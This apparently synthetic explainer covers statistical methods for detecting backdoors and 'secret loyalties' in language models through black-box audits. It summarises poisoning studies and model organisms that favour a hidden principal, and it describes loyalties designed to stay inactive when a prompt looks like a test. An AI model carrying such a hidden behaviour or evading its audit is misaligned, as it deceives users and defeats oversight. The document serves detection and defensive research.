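# Statistical design for detecting hidden triggered behaviours in language models

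## What is being searched for, and how a search can go wrong

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write answers to prompts. Some language models carry a hidden behaviour: they answer most prompts as an ordinary model would and behave differently only in circumstances their testers do not know. An auditor can look for such a behaviour by sending prompts and reading the answers. But the same prompt can draw a different answer each time, and the auditor has to try many guesses at the behaviour, so some wrong guesses will look right by chance and a right guess may look wrong. Statistical design means deciding before the search which answers to compare, how many prompts to send and how large a difference counts as a finding.

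### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model has learned in training to show only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) mixed poisoned examples into a model's training data to create a harmless backdoor that made it switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. They then counted how often the model switched with the trigger, without it, and with a similar-looking string. The backdoor was precise, and the model kept writing in English after the similar-looking string. In a separate experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger. Typical evaluations can miss a backdoor because the behaviour appears only under such specific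 conditions.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secret loyalty as a model's undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of one actor, called the principal. The principals it discusses are hostile states, executives of AI companies and other powerful actors. A harmless example would be a shopping assistant that always recommends one manufacturer's kettle over equally good ones and never mentions the preference.

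The kettle assistant's hidden behaviour activates when the user is choosing between close substitutes and the principal makes one of them. This activation condition is broader than a fixed trigger such as a single word. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a short summary of the paper by Kwon and colleagues, classifies loyalties by the breadth of their activation and action. Activation can range from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to the model's own continuous reading of the context, and action can range from one pre-specified act to whatever the model judges useful.

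Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place backdoors and loyalties on one spectrum. They define a narrow secret loyalty as a measurable rise in the probability of outputs that favour the principal, relative to the baseline model, that occurs only when the activation condition holds. Under this definition, detection is a statistical problem of finding a difference between two probabilities.

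Definitions of "secret loyalty" vary. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use "sophisticated secret loyalties" only for models that scheme on an attacker's behalf across diverse situations without needing a trigger, and they judge that current models lack the abilities to do this. The wider sense, which includes narrow loyalties, is more useful for testing because researchers have already built models with narrow loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne treat systematic ideological bias separately and consider it relatively easy to detect in standard evaluations.

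Researchers test detection methods on model organisms, models to which they have deliberately given a known hidden behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 of them with 14 different behaviours. One kind gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else; another has a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions in favour of one politician, when the user already held extreme views that would help him or her. The activation rate, the share of exposed prompts on which the behaviour appears, was about 70% at each size. (A prompt is exposed if it contains the trigger or meets the activation condition, and the exposure rate is the share of test prompts that do.)

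Even a documented behaviour needs checking before a model is used to test a detection method. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports screening 13 AuditBench organisms against preregistered criteria. Each organism had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the original model did, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference above 20 percentage points. Seven passed. If a detection method finds nothing in one of the other six, the method may have failed, or there may have been little to find.

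### Why the search is large

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Srivastava (2026) formalises this setting in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* and distinguishes passive evaluators, who draw prompts at random from a fixed test distribution, from adaptive evaluators, who choose each prompt based on earlier answers. White-box auditors can also search the model's weights, the numbers set by training, for malicious patterns, but customers who rent a model over the internet usually don't have access to the weights.

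A black-box auditor's findings depend heavily on what the auditor already knows. Lamerton and Roger tried five prompting techniques on their organisms, varying how much the auditor knew. Prompts based only on the general idea of a secret loyalty never revealed it, nor did prompts that also used the activation condition. Prompts that used the principal's name did better, but no technique succeeded in more than 17% of its 30 answers from any one model.

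The name used in a test matters, because wrong names give almost no hint of the right one. In held-out test conversations about other politicians, the loyalty appeared at most once in 100. This precision came from training examples that taught the model to refuse in similar-seeming cases. When Lamerton and Roger left those examples out, the behaviour spread to 19% of the conversations about other politicians, mostly those politically close to the principal. An auditor cannot count on an attacker leaving them out, and so has to try the candidates one by one.

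The number of possibilities to search multiplies with the number of scenarios and behaviours. A model might favour a company in product advice but not in summaries of court cases, and it might do so by praising the company, leaving out criticism or disparaging a rival. With 100 principals, 20 scenarios and 5 behaviours, there are 10,000 combinations, and testing each with 100 prompts would take a million queries.

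### One candidate, then a hundred

Even a much smaller search shows the difficulty. An auditor lists 100 candidate principals, pairs each with a matched control (a comparable actor whom nobody suspects), and asks the model 100 forced-choice questions about each pair, such as which of two firms should win a contract. Assume that an unaffected model picks the candidate half the time.

The null hypothesis for each candidate is that the candidate has no special effect on the model's behaviour, which here means that the model picks it with probability 0.5. The method also applies to behaviours other than loyalties. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines any behaviour by a null hypothesis that the tester can reject. One of its example null hypotheses is that no more than 20% of a model's summaries of a famous novel are longer than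 100 words.

The p-value is the probability, calculated as if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the model picks one candidate 60 times out of 100, the p-value is the probability of 60 or more picks, which is 0.028. P-values are useful because, when the null hypothesis is true, they fall at or below any chosen level α with probability at most α. Madras and colleagues take this property as their definition. An auditor who will accept a 5% risk of a false positive per candidate therefore sets the threshold at 59 picks, which an unaffected model reaches 4.4% of the time. It would reach a threshold of 58 picks 6.7% of the time.

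If a candidate without any effect clears the bar, the auditor has a false positive. If a real principal falls short of it, that is a false negative. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size when it is present, and the size matters a great deal:

| How often the model really picks the candidate | Chance of 59 or more picks in 100 |
|---|---|
| 50% (null hypothesis true) | 4.4%, all false positives |
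| 55% | 24% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 70% | 99% |

Suppose one of the 100 candidates on the list is a real principal, whom the model picks 60% of the time, and the other 99 have no effect. On average, 4.4 of the 99 will still pass the test, and the real principal will pass with probability 0.62. The auditor ends up with about five names, of which more than four are wrong, although each has a p-value below 0.05. People often misread a p-value of 0.028 as a 2.8% chance that the candidate has no effect, but most candidates on this list with such a p-value have no effect.

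A search can also miss the real principal because its questions rarely or never meet the activation condition. Suppose that each question has a one-in-ten chance of meeting the condition, and that the model always picks the principal when the condition is met and half the time otherwise. The model then picks the principal 55% of the time overall, and power drops to 24%. If no question meets the condition, the principal cannot be distinguished from the other 99 candidates, and more questions of the same kind will not help.

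### Three questions that need different guarantees

How the auditor should treat five names depends on the purpose of the audit. A ministry deciding whether to install a model may only want to know whether it has any hidden behaviour at all. It then needs a guarantee about how often the audit as a whole would raise an alarm on a clean model, one that is known or assumed to have no such behaviour. If one name over the bar counts as an alarm, this would happen about 99% of the time, provided the 100 tests are independent, which makes the audit useless to the ministry. Counting the names works better. Fewer than two clean models in a thousand would have twelve or more candidates over the bar, so twelve names would be good evidence that something is wrong, possibly with the choice of controls. Yet the auditor could not point to any one of the twelve with confidence, since four or five of them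 may well have passed the bar by chance.

Naming a candidate as involved means accusing a firm, a person or a state, and a single wrong name can do real damage. An auditor who plans to publish names will want to limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests.

A research team that plans to recheck every name with fresh prompts can tolerate some mistakes, but it needs to know the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of reported findings that are false. This rate can be high in searches without safeguards. Madras and colleagues estimated rates of roughly 0.4 to 0.95 for several searches that language models conducted.

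These guarantees all limit false alarms, so an auditor who never reports anything satisfies them. The value of a "nothing found" report therefore depends on the power of the search. In the running example, the auditor would miss a principal with a 60% preference 38 times in 100. Madras and colleagues note that power in the usual sense is hard to define for an open-ended search, because nobody can list the true effects, so they count true discoveries for a given number of queries instead. The usual definition still works for a fixed list of 100 candidates, but the auditor has to commit to an effect size worth detecting.

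### Why researchers study this now

Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues base their case for urgency on two observations. Researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that evade black-box audits, and one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive queries. These observations show that the technique works on a small scale and that a deployed model can give one person's opinions special weight. They do not prove that anyone has deployed a secretly loyal model, and a model may consult someone's views without anyone having trained it to. The paper argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a developer declares openly, but that undeclared loyalties have to be found by technical means.

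The incentive to install a hidden triggered behaviour grows as people use AI more. According to a figure cited by Banerjee and Aarne, 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week.

Kwon and nine co-authors posted a research agenda on 13 May 2026, and others have taken it up. The research training programme MATS offers a stream, *Alfie Lamerton & Joe Kwon*, on building model organisms of secret loyalties and stress-testing detection methods. In July the research organisation Apart Research held a hackathon on the subject. One participant's account, *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*, describes a search much like the running example. The participant gave a model organism business and legal scenarios that differed only in the company named, and reported a clear bias towards the target. The account includes no significance test and no result for a clean model,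 so a reader cannot tell how often the same procedure would find an equally clear bias in a model with no loyalty.

For behavioural tests, the agenda calls for a prioritised set of principals, scenarios in which their interests are at stake, and matched controls. If the auditor cuts the list from 100 candidates to 20 and keeps the bar at 59, an unaffected model produces 0.9 false positives on average instead of 4.4, but principals left off the shorter list are never tested. All of these figures assume that an unaffected model picks the candidate half the time, and the matched controls are needed to justify that assumption.

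## Choosing controls and stating the null hypothesis

Language models often prefer one name to another even when nobody has given them a hidden loyalty. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports an experiment in which three commercial models recommended skincare products from sets of ten with identical ratings, prices, review counts and descriptions. In each set, one product had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names. No model recommended an invented brand in either English or Chinese.

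The running example assumes that a clean model picks the candidate half the time. Suppose instead that the auditor pairs a famous firm with an obscure one, and that a clean model picks the famous firm 60% of the time because of its fame. The firm then reaches the bar of 59 picks in 62% of audits, as often as a real principal with a 60% preference would. Asking more questions raises this false positive rate, and with 1,000 questions the clean model would fail the test almost every time.

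The auditor therefore needs to test the null hypothesis that the model picks the candidate as often as it would without a hidden loyalty, rather than half the time. Nobody can directly observe how often the model would pick the candidate without the loyalty, so the auditor has to estimate that rate from a comparison.

### Three ways to make the comparison

In a name swap, the auditor copies a prompt about the candidate, replaces the candidate's name with a matched control's, and compares the answers to the two versions. The running example instead puts both names in one prompt and forces a choice. The auditor should reverse the order of the names in half of these prompts, because an unsure model may default to a particular option, as *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns.

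Everything except the name has to stay the same, including the language and wording of the question. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) reports that one system recommended mostly global suppliers when asked in English, but named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language. In *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), a model asked to name a brand gave its usual answer 89% of the time, but chose that brand only 31% of the time when it had to pick one.

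A good control resembles the candidate in fame, size and reputation, but a control that is too similar may also trigger the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's less selective 7-billion-parameter model displayed the loyal behaviour in 77% of conversations about its principal, in 9 of 17 about a politician with similar politics, and in none of 11 about a more distant one. An auditor would see a gap of 24 percentage points with the similar politician as the control, and 77 points with the more distant one. The counts are small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between these gaps is a reason to use several controls at different distances from the candidate.

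In a reference-model comparison, the auditor sends the same prompts, with the same name, to a second model that is presumed clean, and compares how often each model favours the candidate. If both models favour a famous firm because of its fame, that preference cancels out in the comparison. Differences in the models' general habits remain, such as when one model approves more contracts than the other, whoever the bidder is.

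The auditor can also keep the model and the names fixed and add or remove the suspected activation condition. To test whether a model favours a firm only when the model is advising a government, the auditor can write one version of the prompt as a ministry and the other as a private buyer. In Lamerton and Roger's three main models, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and in at most 5 of 200 that concerned the relevant politician but did not meet it.

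An auditor can remove a condition in several ways, which can give different results. The less selective model showed the behaviour in 5% of conversations with users who held no extreme view, but in 39% of those with users who held an extreme view against the politician. An auditor whose only controls were moderate users would wrongly conclude that the model responded only to extreme supporters.

Added text can also change a clean model's answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, put a role instruction in front of a healthcare question. GPT-4's answers changed significantly when it was told to act as a comedian, but not when it was told to act as a doctor or nurse. Some smaller models' answers changed significantly even with the medical roles. An auditor who adds a condition should therefore also test an irrelevant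 addition of similar length, to measure how much added text alone changes the answers.

### Subtracting twice

Combining the name swap with the reference model removes more than either comparison alone. Suppose that the auditor asks about one firm at a time, and that each model recommends giving the firm a contract at these rates:

| | Candidate | Matched control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
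| Reference model | 65% | 50% | 15 points |
| Difference | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points |

In the suspect model, swapping the control's name for the candidate's gives a 20-point advantage, but the reference model also gives the candidate a 15-point advantage, perhaps because the firm has a better reputation. The candidate gets 15 more points from the suspect model than from the reference model, but the control also gets 10 more, because the suspect model is more generous to everyone. After the auditor removes both effects, only 5 points remain.

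This quantity is called a difference of differences:

D = (s_A − s_B) − (r_A − r_B)

Here s and r are the rates for the suspect and reference models, A is the candidate and B is the control. The new null hypothesis is that D is zero. In a forced choice, picking the candidate means not picking the control, so D equals twice the difference between the two models' rates of picking the candidate, and the auditor only has to compare those two rates.

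Each subtraction adds noise. A rate near 50% estimated from 100 answers has a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 5 percentage points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 7 points, and D, which uses four rates, has one of about 10. A difference of 5 points would be too small to distinguish from that noise. If an auditor runs all four combinations both with and without the activation condition, the comparison uses eight rates and its standard error rises to about 14 points.

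The method also needs baseline rates far enough from 0% and 100% to rise or fall. In the skincare experiment, invented brands never beat the real one, so a model with a secret loyalty to the real brand would have given the same answers, and subtracting the rates would have given zero. An auditor can avoid this by adjusting the questions until the reference model picks each name a reasonable share of the time, for example by offering a better price under the less famous name.

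### Which model can serve as the reference

The subtraction removes only preferences that the suspect and the reference share. *How Language Models Learn Taste* found that, when asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named the company's own product, Claude, in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models named it in 15%. Comparing an Anthropic model with one of the others as the reference would therefore show a very large effect, but a model may favour its own name without anyone having secretly trained it to. The differences don't always favour the developer. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome browser less often than other developers' models did.

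The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues for using models from several developers, because one principal is unlikely to have compromised all of them. If one model has a hidden loyalty, the others should disagree with it. The essay says this fails if a single actor has compromised every developer's models, or if one company is so far ahead that no comparable model exists. Models from different developers also differ in their ordinary preferences, so an auditor can use disagreement to decide where to look, but not to establish a loyalty.

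An earlier version of the suspect model is a closer reference because it shares more of the suspect's behaviour, provided that it predates the tampering. If it already has the loyalty, subtracting its results from the suspect's removes the effect the auditor is looking for.

Researchers who build their own model organisms can use even more closely matched controls. *LoyalLens*, a July 2026 project by the GitHub user 2vane, compared a loyal model with a control whose training data differed in only about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) of the answers. This makes it far easier to attribute a difference between the models to the loyalty. However, the project relies mainly on the models' internal activations, and an auditor of a purchased model has no such control.

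The auditor should query both models during the same period, because a model behind an online service can change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) repeated an audit of how a model treated different names and backgrounds. The measured advantage of an elite education fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations in a year, and was 0.38 another five weeks later. The earlier answers carried no record of which model had produced them, so its identity had to be inferred from the code used to collect them. If a suspect were tested in spring and a reference in autumn, a change of this kind could by itself produce a difference between them.

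### The sign test

After choosing a comparison, the auditor tests whether chance could explain the difference. The sign test does this with matched pairs. For each pair, the auditor records only which side did better, and drops any ties. If the null hypothesis is true, each remaining pair is equally likely to favour either side, and the number favouring the candidate follows a binomial distribution with probability 0.5. The running example's 59-pick threshold comes from a sign test.

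The test assumes that the pairs are independent of each other and that the two sides of each pair are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any result. In the running example, fame breaks exchangeability because, when a clean model has information about only one of the firms, swapping the labels changes the probability of some results.

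The same test works better when each pair consists of the suspect's and the reference's answers to the same question. Suppose both models choose between the candidate and its control 100 times. They agree on 70 questions, both picking the candidate on 51 and the control on 19. On the other 30, the suspect picks the candidate 21 times and the reference picks it 9 times. The suspect's total of 72 picks for the candidate has a p-value below 0.00001 against the 50% null, but the reference also picked the candidate 60 times. The sign test on the 30 disagreements gives a p-value of 0.021, which is much weaker evidence but much closer to what the auditor wants to know.

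### The permutation test

Reducing each pair to a win or a loss discards information when the answers are long texts or graded scores. A permutation test can use any measure of the difference between two groups of answers. It works as follows:

1. Collect the answers for the candidate and for the control, and compute the difference between the groups, such as the gap in average favourability.
2. Pool the answers, deal them at random into two new groups of the same sizes, and compute the difference again.
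3. Repeat this B times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.
4. Compute the p-value as (1 + count) / (1 + B).

If the null hypothesis is true, all the pooled answers are exchangeable, meaning that every reordering is equally probable, so the real grouping is no more probable than any other. With three answers in each group there are 20 possible groupings, so no p-value can be below 0.05. With larger groups, the limit depends on the number of shuffles, and 999 shuffles cannot give a p-value below 0.001. Shuffling needs no extra queries because it reuses the same answers.

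The auditor can break exchangeability when collecting the answers, for example by giving the candidate easier prompts than the control or prompts from a different week. The safest design uses the same prompts for both names and shuffles the labels only among answers to the same prompt.

Rauba and colleagues apply the test to the meaning of whole answers. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measure how similar the answers are within the original group and across the two groups, and test whether those similarities differ. They shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores, because the scores depend on one another and are not exchangeable. The procedure works for a changed prompt or a changed model. At their sample size, only two of the models they tried gave answers significantly different from GPT-4's. They stress that failing to find a difference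 does not prove that two models answer identically.

Such a measure is too broad for a loyalty search. It detects any change in meaning, and answers about two firms differ in meaning because they discuss different firms. The auditor should hide the names before comparing the texts, or score how favourable each answer is, so that the test responds to favouritism in a particular direction.

Rauba and colleagues also changed healthcare prompts in ways that should not affect the recommendation, such as using a different patient name, and in ways that should, such as using a different cholesterol level. The share of irrelevant changes that their test flags estimates its false-positive rate in practice. A loyalty auditor can estimate this rate by running the full procedure on pairs of names that nobody suspects.

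### Testing whether a name stands out

Even a valid test on answers can address the wrong hypothesis. A model probably treats almost any two names a little differently, and the test will detect this given enough answers. To support an accusation, the auditor has to show that the candidate stands out from comparable names.

For this, the auditor ranks names instead of shuffling answers. The auditor computes D the same way for the candidate and each control, then finds the candidate's rank. If the candidate is an ordinary member of the group, every rank is equally likely. With m controls, first place therefore has a p-value of 1/(m + 1), which is 0.20 with four controls and 0.05 with nineteen. Collecting more answers per name makes the ranking more reliable but cannot lower this minimum p-value.

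*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) uses the same argument to test whether a model was trained on a set of test questions. It compares the probability that the model assigns to the questions in their published order with the probabilities it assigns to shuffled orders. If the model was not trained on the questions, nothing would make the published order more probable than a shuffled one, so it is equally likely to take any rank among them.

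*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals. If each serves as a control for the others, the lowest possible p-value from ranking them is 0.04. That p-value is useful if the auditor suspected a particular principal beforehand, but not if the auditor searched through all 25, because one of them always ranks first.

### A null hypothesis that randomisation makes exact

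Sometimes the tester can avoid making any assumptions about the model. DyePack (Cheng et al.) detects whether a model has trained on a published test's questions. Before release, the test's creators add questions that contain trigger phrases and randomly choose the "correct" answer for each phrase. A model that trained on the test learns to give these answers when it sees the phrases.

Suppose that there are B trigger phrases and K answer options. For each phrase, the tester finds the option that the model chooses most often and checks whether it matches the random target. A clean model may have strong preferences, perhaps for option A, but its choices cannot depend on targets that it has never seen. Each phrase therefore matches with probability exactly 1/K, independently of the others, and the number of matches follows a binomial distribution:

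P(at least t matches) = Σ C(B, i) (1/K)^i (1 − 1/K)^(B−i), summed from i = t to B

With a single trigger and ten options, a clean model has a 10% chance of being falsely accused. In the experiments, this happened to two of five clean models, which matched the only target on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. With eight triggers, a clean model has a probability of 0.00000073 of matching seven or more targets. The models trained on the test matched seven or eight of the eight targets, and the clean ones matched at most one.

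The calculation works because the testers chose the targets at random. In a loyalty audit, an attacker chose the principal, and the auditor cannot assign fame or reputation at random. The auditor can randomise the order of the names and which of several equally good bids carries each name. This protects the comparison against position bias and differences in bid quality, but the names still differ in fame, so the controls remain necessary. DyePack also has to be built into a test before the test is released, whereas a loyalty auditor usually receives a finished model.

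### When the model recognises the test

All of these comparisons assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in normal use. A hidden behaviour can be designed to violate this assumption. Lamerton and Roger, for example, gave an automated auditor instructions in which one activation condition was evidence that the scenario was real and not a researcher probing the model.

If a loyalty activates only when a prompt doesn't look like a test, prompts that all look like tests will leave it inactive for both the candidate and the control. The difference between them is then zero in the test but not in use, and neither more prompts of the same kind nor better controls will reveal it. The auditor has to make the prompts more realistic, for example by basing them on real requests.

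A model with no loyalty may also respond differently to the two versions of a prompt because it recognises one as a test. A request to compare two real suppliers looks ordinary, but it may look artificial when one supplier doesn't exist. If a model is more cautious when it suspects a test, it will answer the two versions differently. Comparing it with a reference model removes this effect only if both models recognise the test equally well. An auditor can reduce the problem by asking readers to rate both versions for realism before the search starts, and discarding pairs whose ratings differ.

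### An audit of three loyal models

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger) shows how these controls work in a real audit. The researchers audited three main models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each at five levels of prior knowledge.

The researchers used five prompting techniques in the first part of the audit. They asked the model directly about its loyalty, wrote the opening of its answer, wrote the opening of a supposedly private scratchpad, had it continue a text outside the usual chat format, or had it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique used ten prompts with three answers each, which gave 30 answers per technique for each model and level. The table counts only detections that the researchers confirmed by hand, out of 150 answers per model and level.

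| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2 and the activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2 and the principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Everything | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

At level 4, the highest detection rate for any single technique was 17%, from asking the 7B model direct questions. The other four techniques found nothing on that model. The original models, which did not have the loyalty, produced no confirmed detections at any level, so even these low rates are informative.

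The zeros at levels 1 to 3 are weaker evidence than they look. Thirty answers per technique cannot exclude a low rate, and most of these prompts tried to make the model reveal its loyalty without recreating the situation in which it acts on it. In the researchers' own test conversations, which did recreate that situation, the same models usually acted on the loyalty but almost never did the same for another politician. Swapping names in that situation would easily have revealed the difference, but testers would have needed to know the situation and include the right name, which is hard.

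In the second part, the researchers used Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds whole conversations with a model. They ran 20 audits for each model at each level. At levels 1 to 3, the loyal behaviour never appeared. At level 5, people who read the transcripts found it in 40% of audits for the 1.5B model, 50% for the 7B model and 40% for the 32B model.

These rates are less convincing when compared with the reference model's. The original 1.5B model, which had no loyalty, produced loyal-looking answers in 14 of its 20 audits (70%), against 8 of 20 (40%) for the loyal version. If the two models behaved alike, a gap this large in either direction would arise by chance about 11% of the time, so it does not show that the loyalty made the model safer. The reference result does show that a small model may go along with extreme requests whoever benefits. Without a reference, an auditor would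 have counted those 14 audits of a clean model as evidence of loyalty.

Swapping the principal's name for other names can distinguish loyalty from general compliance. The researchers repeated the level-5 prompts on the loyal 7B model, replacing the principal's name with those of four other politicians. The model showed the loyal behaviour in 18% of 50 answers with the true principal's name, and in 4 to 8% with the other names. Petri's scores also separated the principal from the others on three of four scales at level 5, but they did not at level 4.

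The paper's confidence intervals for the 18% and the 4 to 8% overlap. These percentages correspond to 9 of 50 answers for the principal and 2 to 4 of 50 for each of the four controls. A one-sided permutation test that treats the answers as independent gives a p-value of about 0.12 against the highest control and 0.03 against the lowest. Against all four pooled, the p-value is between 0.005 and 0.02, depending on their exact counts. The pooled comparison is therefore reasonable evidence of a special response to this name. However, if we only rank the five names, the principal's first place has a p-value of 0.20, which is weak evidence.

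The researchers swapped names only on the loyal 7B model, so the full difference of differences cannot be calculated. This matters less for the prompting techniques, because the original 7B model gave no loyal answers about the principal. It matters more for Petri, because original models also produced loyal-looking transcripts. Lamerton and Roger themselves say that verification depends on comparing rates against matched controls.

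### The hackathon audit

The participant in the July 2026 hackathon used a simpler version of the same design. The 7B model organism being tested denied any loyalty when asked directly. In paired business and legal scenarios, it recommended strict scrutiny for the control company but defended market concentration and suggested public-relations strategies for the target company.

The participant's post does not include a sign test, which would have been easy to add. If all of five independent scenarios had favoured the target, the p-value would have been 1/32, or about 0.03. With only four scenarios, it could not have gone below 0.06. This calculation assumes that a clean model would treat the two companies alike, which the participant could have tested by running the same scenarios on the model the organism was made from.

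## How many queries a search needs

The number of questions an auditor needs to ask depends on what would count as evidence. Some hidden behaviours are unmistakable when they appear, such as a model urging its user to commit violence on a politician's behalf, and one clear instance may be enough. Others only make the model more likely to make certain choices that an unaffected model also makes some of the time, so the auditor needs enough answers to distinguish the difference from chance.

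### What it means to find nothing

Suppose that a model shows an unmistakable behaviour in a share p of its answers to a certain kind of prompt. A single answer misses the behaviour with probability 1 − p, and n independent answers all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

A behaviour with a rate of 1% will therefore stay hidden through 30 answers 74% of the time. An auditor who has seen no hits can use the same formula to ask which rates would have made that result unlikely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

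p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 30 answers the bound is 9.5%. This is the most that a single technique's zero in Lamerton and Roger's audit could have ruled out, even if its 30 answers had been independent. Solving for n instead gives the number of clean answers needed to rule out a given rate:

| Rate to rule out | Clean answers needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

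The number of queries needed is approximately 3 divided by the rate of the behaviour. The upper bound on the rate never reaches zero, however many answers the auditor collects. Chang (2026) makes this point about any run of failures in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*. Such a run can support the claim that a probability is below some small value, but not that it is zero.

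Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight test suites and found that seven had at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1%. The largest had 2,100, too few to rule out 0.1%. Kaur also warns that the bound covers only the kind of prompt tested. If the behaviour appears only in prompts that the test never draws, clean answers place no limit on how often it will appear in use.

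How far a clean result should reduce the auditor's suspicion is a separate matter. It depends on how often the same procedure would catch an affected model. Let q₁ be the chance that one run of the procedure produces a hit on an affected model, and q₀ the chance that it does so on a clean one. After n runs without a hit, the auditor should multiply the odds that the model is affected by

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

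In one of Kaur's illustrations, the detection rate q₁ is 0.9 and the false-positive rate q₀ is 0.1, so a single clean run cuts the odds that the model has the hidden behaviour to a ninth of their previous value. If the two rates are equal, a clean result doesn't change the odds. Auditors can estimate q₁ by running the procedure on a model organism. Lamerton and Roger's prompts detected nothing in loyal models unless they included the principal's name, so a clean result from prompts without the name is very weak evidence that an unknown model is clean.

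A run here means a fresh start. An expert who sends a hundred probes and adjusts each one based on the previous answer has completed one run, as Kaur points out, because the probes depend on each other.

### Why three answers to one prompt are not three observations

Answers to the same prompt share its wording, scenario and names. If that wording doesn't meet the activation condition, repeating the prompt won't reveal the hidden behaviour. The intraclass correlation r measures this dependence. It is 0 when answers to one prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 when answers to the same prompt always agree.

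With m answers per prompt, the variance of the estimated rate is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent answers that would be equally precise. For 10 prompts sampled three times each, the consequences are:

| Correlation r | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound after no hits |
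|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 15 | about 15% |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | about 26% |

In the last row, each prompt either always produces the behaviour or never does, so the auditor has effectively made 10 observations. The 15% in the middle row comes from a beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends. It assumes that each prompt has its own rate and that these rates follow a beta distribution. Putting the effective sample size of 15 into the zero-hit formula gives 18%, but Kaur warns against this shortcut because the effective sample size describes a variance and is not a count of trials.

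Measured correlations can be high. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, found a correlation of 0.258 within prompts. With 20 answers per prompt, the design effect was 5.90, so 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* (2026) reports correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated runs on a programming benchmark.

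As the number of repeated answers to one prompt, m, grows, the effective number of independent answers approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between answers, but cannot exceed it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) gives an example in which models rated the same item ten times. For the least correlated model, ten ratings were equivalent to 1.81 independent ones, twenty would be equivalent to 1.89, and no number of ratings could be equivalent to more than 1.99.

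An auditor with a budget of 30 answers should usually write 30 prompts and ask each one once. The prompts have to differ in substance. Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4 for prompts made from templates, with 25 variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between variants.

The auditor should also report which unit the counts refer to, such as prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the published safety report for Claude 2, an Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts produced at least one response more harmful than a fixed refusal. A reader cannot work out from this what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful, which is the figure that matters to users.

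Clustering can help the auditor when two models answer the same prompts, because a difficult or one-sided prompt affects both models and its effect largely cancels in the comparison. Applying a design effect would therefore correct in the wrong direction, so *Who Gets Named* does not apply one to comparisons between models and instead shuffles the outcomes within each prompt.

### How many forced choices reveal a preference

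In the running example, 100 questions gave the auditor 62% power to detect a 60% preference. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which still means missing one real effect in five.

A formula based on the normal distribution gives the approximate number of independent questions:

n ≈ [(0.5 × z_α + z_β × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

Here p is the true rate at which the model picks the candidate. The bar is z_α standard errors above 50%, where z_α is 1.645 for a threshold of 0.05. z_β sets how far the true rate must be above the bar, and is 0.842 for 80% power. For a true preference of 65%, the numerator is 0.822 + 0.401 and the denominator is 0.15. The ratio is 8.16, and its square is 66.6, so the auditor needs about 67 questions.

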